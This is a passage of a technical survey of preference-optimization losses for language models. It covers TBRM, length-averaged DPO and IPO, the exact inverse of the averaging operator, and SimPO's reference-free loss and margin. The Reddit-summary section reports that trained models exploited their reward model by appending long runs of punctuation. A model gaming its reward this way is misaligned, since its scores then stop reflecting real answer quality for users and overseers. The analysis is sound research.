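( v_ℓ(x) − R(x, y)/β + ln[π_ℓ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )².

This is ShiQ's prompt equation without the reference's level. The table gives the average accuracy, over six math benchmarks, of two Qwen2.5-Math models trained on about 17,400 competition problems.

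| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

The gains are about one point. TBRM also needs fewer computing resources than PPO because it has no value network. With one answer per prompt, it used a third less memory and ran 1.3 times as fast on the larger model.

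TBRM works without the subtraction that helped ShiQ, likely because its β of 0.002 turns a reward of 1 into a term of 500 in the loss. The initial level of the logits is probably small by comparison.

Yuan and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy's J can fall below the optimum with finite data. The bound depends on how well the data cover the states visited by every policy the model can represent, including bad ones. In many decision problems, this is a much weaker requirement than covering whole trajectories. For text, the two requirements coincide because the state just before the last token contains nearly the entire answer, so the bound is less reassuring for language models.

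Researchers disagree about how stable such training is. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that storing Q-values directly in the model's weights is unstable because the learning target moves as the policy changes. Methods can also reuse old data without a Bellman equation. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on math and code with a simple method that reuses earlier samples, and leaves value functions for future work.

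The most recent variant is a partial return to pairwise losses. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, samples several answers per prompt and subtracts from each answer's TBRM residual the mean residual of the others. Li does this to reduce the variance of the gradient, but it also cancels v_ℓ(x), which is the same for every answer to the prompt. With two answers, the new loss equals CoPG's up to a constant factor. Li gives the new loss a weight of 0.8 to 0.99 and the original TBRM loss the rest, so training still fits the level of v_ℓ(x), though weakly. The optimal policy stays the same because it makes every residual zero.

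Li tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The subtraction raised the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts from 74% to 84%, the best result in a comparison that included DPO and IPO. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 55% to 56%, but it rose to 64% when Li also relabeled failed answers by replacing the puzzle's target with the number the model had reached.

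## How averaging log-likelihoods changes the optimal policy

The log-ratio of a completion is a sum over its tokens, so long completions tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones. Supervised fine-tuning usually averages over tokens instead, and many developers now do the same in preference training by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a language model, uses this form of DPO with β = 5. Its stated reason is that, without the division, the reward gap between two answers of different lengths partly reflects length rather than quality.

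Averaging log-likelihoods changes the optimal policy, unlike the rewritings in the previous section, and has mostly lacked a derivation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that the reference-free loss of *SimPO* (2024) follows from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, except for its length normalization and its margin. They call the normalization an empirical modification, both in SimPO and in length-normalized DPO. Grinsztajn and colleagues, however, derive the normalization by adding a second operator to T_R.

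### The averaging operator

The averaging operator F turns a policy π into the policy

Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and Z_F(x) is the sum of the numerators over all completions. The numerator is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the average log-likelihood. In the running example, the reference gives every available token probability 1/2, so the geometric mean is 1/2 for S, ab and ac alike. These sum to 3/2, and Fπ_ref gives each completion probability 1/3.

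F only reweights completions by a power that depends on their length. It uses no rewards or state values, so it is not a Bellman backup. T_R also maps policies to policies, but computing it means solving a regularized Bellman equation.

Grinsztajn and colleagues define the target policy as

π = F⁻¹ T_R F π_ref.

This averages the reference, finds the policy that is optimal for R when penalized for leaving the averaged reference, and then undoes the averaging. To get a loss, apply F to both sides, which gives Fπ = T_R F π_ref. Written out, this equation contains three normalizing constants, one for each application of an operator. None of them depends on the completion, so they combine into one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

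R(x, y) = (β/|y|) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x).

We call c(x) the per-token baseline. Like β ln Z(x) in ordinary DPO, it cancels from the reward difference of a pair, and the loss is

h( (β/|y_w|) ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Averaging changes only the step from the reward to the policy. The link loss h still determines which reward difference the judges' choices imply.

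### The exact inverse of F

Grinsztajn and colleagues give the inverse as F⁻¹π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^|y|. This formula is incomplete, because applying it to Fπ_ref does not return π_ref. In the running example, π_ref is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and Fπ_ref is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Raising each entry of Fπ_ref to the power of its response's length gives 1/3, 1/9 and 1/9, which rescale to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

The problem is the constant Z_F. F divides each geometric mean by Z_F, so raising the result to the power |y| leaves a factor of Z_F^(−|y|). This factor depends on length, and rescaling all completions by a common number can't remove it. The exact inverse of a policy μ is

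F⁻¹μ(y|x) = [z μ(y|x)]^|y|,

where z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With finitely many completions, the sum rises continuously from zero without limit as z grows, so there is exactly one such z. In the example z is 3/2, and the formula returns 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 as it should.

The printed formula therefore omits the factor z^|y|, which is exponential in length. The formula is correct if all completions have the same length, but otherwise it gives short ones too much probability. If μ is uniform over N completions, the formula makes each one-token completion N times as likely as each two-token completion, even when the reward is zero everywhere.

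The loss is unaffected, because its derivation applies F only in the forward direction. But anyone who uses the printed formula to predict what a trained model should do will get the wrong policy.

### Solving for the policy

The results from here on are derived from the reward equation above and are not taken from the paper. Solving that equation for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y| (R(x, y) − c(x)) / β ).

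The baseline c(x) makes these probabilities sum to one. As c increases, the sum falls continuously from infinity to zero, so for finitely many completions exactly one value works. Ordinary DPO also has a normalizing constant, which it subtracts once from the log-probability of every completion. Here the constant is subtracted once per token, so it shifts each completion's log-probability in proportion to its length.

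In the running example, with β = 1 and u = exp(−c), the condition is

½u + ¼ · 16u² + ¼u² = 1.

The 16 is exp(2 ln 4), since ab has two tokens. The positive solution is u = 0.430, so c = 0.844.

| Completion | Length | Reward | Reference | Ordinary DPO | Averaged DPO | Printed inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.215 | 6/23 = 0.261 |
| ab | 2 | ln 4 | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.739 | 16/23 = 0.696 |
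| ac | 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.046 | 1/23 = 0.043 |

We can check the last two columns with the reward equation, by which the average log-ratios of ab and S should differ by ln 4, or 1.386. The difference is 0.542 + 0.844 = 1.386 for the exact solution but 0.512 + 0.651 = 1.162 for the printed inverse, so a model with the printed inverse's probabilities would not minimize the loss.

Scaling only the temperature with length has the same problem. If we replace β with β/|y| in DPO's solution but keep a single normalizer Z(x), the reward contains the term (β/|y|) ln Z(x), which does not cancel between answers of different lengths. It cancels only if the normalizer also acts once per token.

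Adding a constant to the reward of every completion raises c by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged, as it should. The formula also implies that c lies strictly between the lowest and highest reward, unless all rewards are equal. If c were above every reward, every completion would lose probability, and if it were below every reward, every completion would gain.

### Which answers gain probability

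The exponent |y|(R − c)/β is positive when the reward R is above c and negative when it is below, and its size is proportional to the completion's length. Among completions with the same reward, longer ones therefore gain more if the reward is above c and lose more if it is below.

S and ac both have reward 0, which is below the baseline c. Ordinary DPO keeps S twice as likely as ac, as in the reference. Averaging makes S 4.7 times as likely, because the gap below the baseline counts once per token, and ac has two tokens while S has one. The effect reverses when rewards are above the baseline. If the reward of S is raised to ln 4, the same as that of ab, the baseline rises to 1.19, still below ln 4, and the optimal policy under averaging gives S probability 0.608 and ab 0.369. S is then 1.6 times as likely as ab, compared with twice as likely under the reference and ordinary DPO.

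Dividing log-likelihoods by length makes the loss insensitive to length in the sense that both answers are on the same per-token scale, so the argument in *Limite 1B* holds for the loss. But it makes the optimal policy more sensitive to length, because converting from that scale back to probabilities of whole answers multiplies by the length again.

For two answers that both have n tokens, the baseline cancels:

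π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] exp( n (R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) / β ).

This is DPO's formula with temperature β/n. In the example, the optimal policy chooses b over c with odds of 16 to 1 after "a", compared with 4 to 1 without averaging.

With β = 5, averaging compares two 500-token answers at a temperature of 5/500 = 0.01. If judges prefer one of them four times in five, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other by 4^100, or about 10^60. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies them by 4^10, or about a million. Matching ordinary DPO's penalty at length n requires multiplying its β by n, which gives β = 50 here. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses different symbols for the two coefficients because one applies per token and the other per response. It also counts any scored end-of-turn token in the length, which matters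 for very short answers.

Training for an epoch or two is unlikely to produce a factor anywhere near 10^60. The formula gives the policy that the loss pushes the model toward, and a real model probably stops well short of it.

### Penalized reward per token

So far c(x) is just a number that makes probabilities sum to one. It is also the best achievable value of a simple objective. For any policy π, define

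ρ(π) = ( E_π[|y| R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) / E_π[|y|].

The numerator assigns a reward of R to each token, for a total of |y|R per answer, and subtracts the usual penalty. The denominator is the expected length. The claim is that c(x) is the maximum of ρ over all policies and that π* is the only policy that reaches it.

The proof takes three steps. The formula for the optimum says that β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = |y|(R(x, y) − c(x)). For any policy π that gives no probability to completions outside the reference's support,

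β KL(π ‖ π*) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[ β ln(π*/π_ref) ]
= β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[|y| R] + c(x) E_π[|y|].

Dividing by the expected length and rearranging gives

ρ(π) = c(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) / E_π[|y|].

The last term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. If π puts probability outside the reference's support, its penalty is infinite, so π can't maximize the objective.

In the running example, ρ is 0.462 for the reference, 0.693 for a policy that always writes ab, 0.789 for the DPO optimum and 0.844 for the averaged optimum, which maximizes ρ. The DPO optimum instead maximizes the ordinary objective J, with a value of 0.560 compared with 0.483 for the averaged optimum.

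The penalty term can also be read as an average over tokens. In *Informational Divergence and Entropy Rate on Rooted Trees with Probabilities*, Böcherer and Amjad (2013) studied codes whose words have different lengths, which form a tree just as completions do. They proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over complete words, divided by the expected length, equals the average divergence at a single branching point, where each point is weighted by how often the first distribution visits it. So if we generate many answers and pick one token at random from all of them, ρ is the expected reward of the answer containing that token, minus β times the expected KL divergence at the point where the model chose it. At the averaged optimum these are 1.148 and 0.303.

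Long answers count for more because they contribute more tokens. A policy can therefore raise its reward per token without writing better answers. Suppose, ignoring the penalty, that a model's answers to a prompt are all 100 tokens long, and half have reward 1 and half have reward 0. The reward per token is 0.5. If the bad answers shrink to 10 tokens, it rises to 100/110, or 0.91, although a user still gets a bad answer half the time. Lengthening the good answers has a similar effect. The trade-off is always among answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own baseline.

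Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, come closest to this interpretation. Their method weights each token's log-ratio by how much attention the model pays to the token when it judges the answer. They also tested a length-normalized version, which did worse on two of three benchmarks, and suggested that it "maximizes the average per-token reward" at the expense of the total. The objective they have in mind, with equal weights on all tokens, is

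E_π[ R(x, y) − (β/|y|) ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

This is an average of ratios, while ρ is a ratio of averages, and the two have different optima. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

R(x, y) = (β/|y|) ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β/|y| + λ,

where λ is the same for every completion. The term β/|y| does not cancel from a pair with different lengths, so the averaged loss does not minimize to this policy. The objective also has an odd property. With zero reward for every completion and β = 1, it lowers the probability of S in the running example from 0.5 to 0.347, so its maximizer writes longer answers for no reason. The averaged loss leaves the reference unchanged in that case.

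Huang and colleagues call the true optimum of their objective intractable, because the expectation is over π while the weighted log-probabilities belong to a different distribution. This mismatch is an obstacle for attention weights, where the penalty depends on how a completion's probability divides among its tokens. With equal weights, however, the penalty depends only on the completion's total probability and length, so the optimum can be written with one unknown constant. Their bound on the distance between the approximate and the true optimum doesn't cover length normalization, because it assumes that the token weights in each completion average to one, and dividing by the length makes them average to 1/|y|.

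### A backup that charges for each token

The optimal policy of an averaged loss is also the solution of a soft Bellman equation in the token-level MDP. Every token costs c(x), the last token earns |y|R(x, y) in addition, and the KL penalty has its usual strength β:

V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s, a) − c(x) + V(s′)) / β ),

with r(s, a) = |y|R(x, y) if a ends the text and zero otherwise, and V(s′) = 0 for a finished text. Following the equation through to the ends of the texts gives

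V(x) = β ln Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( |y| (R(x, y) − c(x)) / β ).

The sum is 1 by the definition of c, so the prompt's value is zero. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, the prompt's value cancels from the loss, but here the charge per token cancels instead.

In the running example, the charge is 0.844 per token. After "a", token b is worth 2 ln 4 − 0.844 = 1.928 and token c is worth −0.844, so the value of that state is ln(½e^1.928 + ½e^(−0.844)) = 1.296. At the prompt, "a" is worth 1.296 − 0.844 = 0.451 and S is worth −0.844, so the value is ln(½e^0.451 + ½e^(−0.844)) = 0. The optimal policy writes "a" with probability 0.785 and then b with probability 16/17, so the probability of ab is 0.739, as shown in the table.

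This also suggests a way to compute c when the tree is small enough. We can guess c and run the backups from the ends of the texts to the prompt. The guess is too low if the prompt's value is positive and too high if it is negative. Because this value always decreases as the guess increases, we can find c by bisection.

The backup makes it possible to read token scores from a model trained with an averaged loss. For the optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio is

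r(s, a) − c(x) + V(s′) − V(s).

This is still an advantage, but for the total reward |y|R with c(x) subtracted at each token, rather than for R. A token that leaves the value of the state unchanged therefore has a score of −c(x) instead of zero. If we subtract c(x) from all the rewards beforehand, the per-token term disappears and the policy is the ordinary KL-regularized optimum for the reward |y|(R − c).

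### The same equation in average-reward problems

Reinforcement learning has a name for a problem in which every step costs the best achievable average. In an average-reward MDP, the process never ends, and the aim is to maximize the long-run reward per step. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derived the regularized Bellman equation for such problems. In the notation used here, it is

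V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s, a) − ρ* + E[V(s′)]) / β ),

where ρ* is the highest achievable average of reward minus penalty.

Text generation becomes a problem of this kind if the process returns to the prompt whenever an answer ends. Each answer is then a cycle of |y| steps. Over many cycles, the average reward per step approaches the expected reward of a cycle divided by its expected length. This ratio is ρ(π), so the optimal average ρ* is c(x). The equation of Neu and colleagues determines V only up to a constant, so we can choose V(x) = 0. Ending a text then leads to a state of value zero, which gives the backup above.

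Their theory requires that every policy have a single long-run distribution over states. A maximum length guarantees this, because every policy must then return to the prompt. They also describe how to solve the equation without knowing ρ* in advance, by subtracting the value of a fixed reference state after every backup. With the prompt as that state and all values starting at zero, the subtracted amounts in the running example are 0, 1.56, 0.33, 1.27 and so on, converging to 0.844.

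One can find c without iterating over values. *EVAL* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) learns the optimal policy for average-reward problems from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Each entry is the probability of a transition under the reference policy, multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by the temperature. Physicists call this a tilted matrix, and *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) connects it to the statistics of rare trajectories with unusually high rewards.

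The running example has two unfinished states, the prompt and the text "a". From the prompt, S leads back to the prompt with weight 1/2, and "a" leads to the second state with weight 1/2. From there, b and c both lead back to the prompt, with a total weight of ½ · 16 + ½ · 1 = 8.5. The matrix is

| From | To the prompt | To "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "a" | 8.5 | 0 |

Its largest eigenvalue solves λ² − 0.5λ − 4.25 = 0, so λ = 2.327, and ln λ = 0.844 is the same baseline as before. The eigenvector's entries are in the ratio 1 to 3.653, and their logarithms are the soft values 0 and 1.296 found above.

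For a language model, this matrix would have a row for every possible unfinished text. Adamczyk and colleagues handle large problems by training a neural network to approximate the eigenvector, but they tested this on standard control tasks, not text. An averaged preference loss can be computed without the matrix or c, because c cancels. The correspondence is useful because known results about average-reward problems also apply to the optimal policy of an averaged loss.

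### When the reward is a mean of token rewards

The factor |y| in the final payment looks artificial if R is a judgment of the whole answer. It disappears if R is itself an average of token rewards,

R(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t r(s_t, a_t).

When R is the average of the token rewards, |y|R is their sum, so each token can receive its own reward when the model generates it. The backup subtracts c(x) from each token's reward, and the policy is the usual KL-regularized optimum for the resulting rewards.

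Suppose b has a token reward of ln 4 and the other tokens have a reward of zero. The mean reward of ab is now ½ ln 4, and the baseline is 0.333.

| Completion | Ordinary optimum for the sum | Averaged optimum for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| ab | 0.571 | 0.513 |
| ac | 0.143 | 0.128 |

Both policies choose b over c four times in five, because ab and ac have the same length. The policies differ only in the charge, which penalizes the second token of ab and ac relative to stopping at S.

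The charge also cancels any constant added to every token reward. Adding 1 to each token reward makes long answers more attractive under the ordinary objective, but under the averaged objective it raises c by 1 and leaves the policy unchanged. The correspondence assumes, however, that judges compare answers by their average quality per token. If they compare total quality instead, the averaged loss fits the wrong model of their choices. The reward it recovers will still match their choices when treated as a reward for whole answers, but multiplying it by |y| will not give the sum the judges used.

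Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, make a similar argument from a different objective. Their penalty compares how often two policies visit each state-action pair, rather than the policies' choices in each state. The optimal visit frequencies have one normalizing constant for all pairs, which plays the same role as c. The total reward of a trajectory with T steps therefore contains T copies of this constant. When two trajectories differ in length, the copies cancel only if each total is divided by its trajectory's length. They offer this as an explanation for why length normalization works.

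Shi and colleagues' loss is still not an average of log-ratios. The probability of visiting a state late in a trajectory depends on all the earlier actions, so the first action's log-ratio appears in every step. Without discounting, it has weight 1 and the last action's has weight 1/T. They also point out that there may be no policy with the visiting frequencies their formula requires, because each state contains the ones before it, and they present the loss as an approximation. The soft values in the token-level backup account for the dependence of later states on earlier actions. For a single answer, where transitions are deterministic, these values telescope, and the result for averaged log-ratios is exact.

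### Completions of unbounded length

If completions have a maximum length, c always exists because there are finitely many completions. Without a maximum length, the sum that defines c has infinitely many terms and may jump past 1 as c changes, in which case no value of c makes the sum equal 1.

Let S(c) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(|y|(R(x, y) − c)/β) over all completions, and suppose that rewards are bounded and that the reference finishes every text with probability one. For c at or above the highest reward, every exponential is at most 1, so S(c) is at most 1. As c decreases, S(c) grows and may become infinite. A baseline exists exactly when S(c) is at least 1 for some c where it is finite. The baseline is then unique because S is strictly decreasing wherever it is finite.

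For example, a reference that stops with probability 1/2 after every token and has only one other token to write gives length n probability 2^(−n). If a one-token answer has reward 0 and all longer ones have reward 1, then with β = 1 the sum is finite for c above 1 − ln 2. The sum grows without limit as c approaches that threshold, so it must equal 1 for some c above it. F is undefined for this reference, because the geometric mean is 1/2 at every length and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The formula for the optimum therefore applies in some cases where the construction that led to it does not. The penalty can be read as an average over tokens, and *Comparing entropy rates on finite and infinite rooted trees* (2016) extends the tree theory for that reading to infinite trees.

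The baseline can fail to exist when long answers are more common. Suppose the rewards are the same, but the reference writes an answer of length n with probability proportional to 1/n³. For every c below 1, the terms for long answers eventually grow exponentially, so S(c) is infinite. At c = 1, S(c) is 0.47. No value of c makes S(c) equal 1, so there is no optimal policy. A policy that writes only answers of at least N tokens earns 1 per token, and its total penalty grows like the logarithm of N. As N increases, the penalty per token shrinks toward zero, and the reward per token net of the penalty approaches 1 without reaching it.

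With a length limit, an optimal policy exists again, but it can still favor very long answers. If the same reference is limited to 1,000 tokens, c is about 0.984, and the optimal policy puts roughly half of its probability on answers of more than 500 tokens. The reference generates such answers only about once in 800,000 attempts, and they score no better than a two-token answer.

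## Length normalization in trained models, with and without a reference

The optimal policy of an averaged loss can be far from anything a developer would want, but training usually stops long before a model reaches it. We therefore need experiments to find out what averaging does in practice.

### Averaged DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested their averaged losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries, then trained it for two epochs with DPO or IPO, using either summed or averaged log-ratios. They also trained a reward model, which matched the human choices on 89% of the training pairs and about 72% of the validation pairs. They used it to relabel the preference pairs and to score the trained models' summaries, so the labels and the final score reflect the same preferences.

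Labels that come from a fixed score never conflict, so DPO's loss has no finite minimum here and its results describe training in progress.

The researchers tried five values of β for each method, then repeated the best runs and had the model write 1,024 summaries every 100 steps. With averaging, the reward rose more slowly at first, then went higher than without it, and settled at a similar level. The averaged versions wrote shorter summaries early on, but by the end of the second epoch their summaries had reached a higher peak length than those of the other versions.

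That late increase looked suspicious, so Grinsztajn and colleagues read some of the summaries. All the methods had begun to exploit the reward model, and they judged the problem worse with averaging, where summaries ended in long runs of punctuation. The examples in their appendix don't show this difference. The most extreme example comes from ordinary DPO and ends in several lines of alternating question and exclamation marks. Several of the averaged models' summaries describe a different post, which may be a mistake in the appendix.

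They also plotted average reward against average length for checkpoints from the first 1.5 epochs, a range that excludes the worst of the exploitation. At a given length, the averaged versions earned a higher reward. This is the paper's main evidence for averaging, but it comes from one dataset, depends on stopping early, and relies on the same reward model that supplied the labels.

### Why β grows with length

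Grinsztajn and colleagues write that the averaged versions worked best with ten times the original β. But the values in their appendix are thirty times the original, at 3 instead of 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 instead of 0.01 for IPO.

A multiple of 30 fits the theory better, since β should grow in proportion to the typical length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) counted a mean of 37.9 tokens in the preferred TL;DR summaries and 35.2 in the rejected ones. The experiment's β values were about a factor of three apart, and of the multiples 10, 30 and 100, 30 is the closest to these lengths.

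The same rule makes sense for runs that stop early. An implicit reward difference of 1 reduces a pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. With averaging and β = 3, the difference reaches 1 when the two answers' average log-ratios are 0.33 apart. With ordinary DPO, β = 0.1 and 36-token answers, it reaches 1 when they are 0.28 apart. In both cases, β determines how far a typical token's log-ratio moves before the pair's weight falls this much.

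If so, the best β should vary less from one dataset to another with averaging than without it. Grinsztajn and colleagues conjectured this but had no evidence for it. Results on longer answers give the conjecture some support. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO and an averaged variant for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, where answers often run to hundreds of tokens. The best β for ordinary DPO was 0.01 or 0.03, in each case the lowest value they tried. For the averaged variant it was 1 for one model and 3, the highest value they tried, for the other two. The best β for ordinary DPO was three to ten times lower than on the short Reddit summaries, while the best β with averaging changed little. The comparison is rough because the models and labels differ, and because the search also settled on a learning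 rate about three times higher for the averaged variant.

The optimum can change even when β is stable. If training reached the optimum, β = 3 would give a temperature of 0.08 for 36-token summaries and 0.0075 for 400-token answers.

Averaging can also enter unintentionally through software. The paper that introduced IPO does not discuss averaging, but Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that the IPO implementation in a widely used Hugging Face training library averages the log-likelihoods. A developer who takes β from a derivation that sums them then gets a penalty that is too weak by a factor of the typical response length.

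### SimPO replaces the reference with random tokens

SimPO also averages log-likelihoods, but it has no reference policy. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, who introduced the method in *SimPO*, left out the reference to avoid running a second model. In their tests, this cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

They also wanted the training score to match the average log-likelihood, which they think roughly guides generation. After DPO training, the winner had a lower average log-likelihood than the loser in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. DPO's objective only requires the winner to gain relative to the reference, so by that objective this is not a failure. Ordinary sampling doesn't maximize average log-likelihood, although beam search with length normalization is meant to.

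The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where γ is a positive margin. Leave the margin at zero for now. The loss then fits a reward of the form R(x, y) = (β/|y|) ln π(y|x) + c(x), and solving for the policy gives

π*(y|x) = exp( |y| (R(x, y) − c(x)) / β ),

where c(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one.

SimPO's loss omits the reference model, which is equivalent to using averaged DPO with a reference that picks tokens uniformly at random. If π_ref gives each of the k tokens in the vocabulary probability 1/k at every step, a completion y has reference probability k^(−|y|), and its average log-ratio is (1/|y|) ln π(y|x) + ln k. The constant ln k cancels when the loss subtracts one completion's average log-ratio from the other's, which leaves SimPO's loss.

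The reference in the running example is uniform, with probability 1/2 for each available token, so SimPO without a margin has the same optimum as averaged DPO and gives ab probability 0.739. SimPO's baseline c is 1.537, which is ln 2 higher than averaged DPO's and above every reward in the example. SimPO's baseline is always above every reward, because a completion with R above c would have a probability greater than one.

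A uniform reference is very different from a fine-tuned language model. If every completion has the same reward, averaged DPO leaves the fine-tuned reference unchanged, but SimPO's exact optimum is uniformly random text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one of which ends the text, that text averages 50,000 tokens.

Realistic rewards change this little. If judges prefer a good answer to random tokens 99 times in 100, the implied reward difference is 4.6. With β = 2, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is then only ten times as high for the good answer as for the random tokens, and random texts vastly outnumber good answers.

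Training doesn't reach this optimum because preference data contain no random text. The loss constrains only the completions in the data, so many policies satisfy it equally well. A run that starts from a fine-tuned model and takes small steps ends near its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model on held-out winning answers. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models, and they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while generating degenerate text. SimPO's success thus depends on where training starts and stops, which the loss does not specify.

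SimPO can also change a model when the labels contain no information. If judges are indifferent between two answers, DPO's expected gradient is zero at the reference policy. SimPO's expected gradient is zero only when both answers have the same average log-likelihood, so training raises the lower average and reduces the higher one until they match.

### How the margin changes the inferred reward

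Meng and colleagues present the margin γ as a change to the Bradley–Terry model, with P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) − γ). In sports models, a term like this represents home advantage. SimPO always gives the advantage to the answer that lost, so the formula no longer describes probabilities. With γ = 1 and two answers with equal reward, each would beat the other with probability 0.27, and these sum to 0.54 instead of 1.

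The loss still implies a definite reward difference, d. With h(z) = −ln σ(z − γ), setting the derivative of p h(d) + (1 − p) h(−d) to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(d − γ)) / (1 + e^(−d − γ)).

For γ = 0, the right side is e^d, and d is the log-odds, as in DPO. The table shows the solution for other margins. Meng and colleagues recommend γ between 0.5 and 1.5, with β between 2 and 2.5.

| Margin γ | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
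|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.40 | 2.63 | 5.09 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.10 | 5.59 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 2.23 | 3.59 | 6.09 |

When p is near 1/2, the margin multiplies the inferred difference by (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 1.86 for γ = 1. When the preference is strong, the margin adds about γ to the difference. Inferred differences therefore grow proportionally more for weak preferences than for strong ones, so changing β cannot undo the effect.

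The distorted differences are also not additive. In the modified running example, where ab has reward 2 ln 4, S has ln 4 and ac has 0, a margin of 1 gives a difference of 2.15 both between ab and S and between S and ac. These sum to 4.31, but comparing ab with ac directly gives 3.72. SimPO's optimum therefore depends on which pairs the data contain, even when judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The same is true of IPO but not of DPO.

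In the original example, S and ac are tied, so the differences are consistent. With β = 1, a margin of 1 raises the inferred reward of ab from 1.39 to 2.15 and its optimal probability from 0.739 to 0.879.

The gradient of this loss keeps pushing, though more weakly, after the winner's average log-likelihood exceeds the loser's by γ/β, whereas *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a strong push that lasts until that point. The push has weight σ(γ − d), which for γ = 1 is 0.73 when d is zero and 0.5 when d equals γ. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5. With γ = 1 and β = 2, a gap of γ/β is 0.5 per token, so two 400-token answers would differ in probability by a factor of e^200.

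In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO models got better at ranking held-out pairs as the margin γ increased. The quality of the models' own responses, measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, first rose and then fell, while the winning answers became less likely.

### Ablations of SimPO

Meng and colleagues removed the averaging and the margin one at a time, using two versions of Mistral 7B. "Base" starts from a model they fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" starts from a publicly released one. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

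| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| SimPO without margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

The margin matters a lot for the first model and little for the second, while averaging matters for both. Without averaging, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and the rank correlation between a text's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO.

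Meng and colleagues attribute this to the pairs in which the winner is longer. A long text has a low total log-likelihood, so training has to inflate its token probabilities to raise that total above a short text's. The theory also suggests a bias toward long texts. Without averaging or a reference, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(R/β). If all rewards are equal, this policy makes every possible text equally likely, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, all but about one in 50,000 texts have the maximum length.

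The ablation shows that a loss without a reference needs averaging, but not that DPO does, because DPO's reference already offsets most of the effect of length. The comparison is also fair only if the run without averaging used a much smaller β, since summed log-likelihoods are hundreds of times larger than averaged ones.

Two older methods help separate the effects of SimPO's components. CPO uses summed log-likelihoods without a reference and adds a supervised term. It scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the paper's settings, and its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. RRHF also has no reference and adds a supervised term, but it averages the log-likelihoods. Its hinge loss has no margin. RRHF also scored below DPO in all four settings, so averaging alone doesn't explain SimPO's results.

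ORPO, which compares the log-odds of the two answers' geometric mean token probabilities, is more closely related to SimPO. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves that the difference in log-odds is at least 1/(1 − q) times the difference in average log-likelihoods, where q is the losing answer's geometric mean token probability. The preference part of ORPO's loss is therefore never larger than a SimPO loss with no margin and β = 1/(1 − q), which is 2 when q is 1/2.

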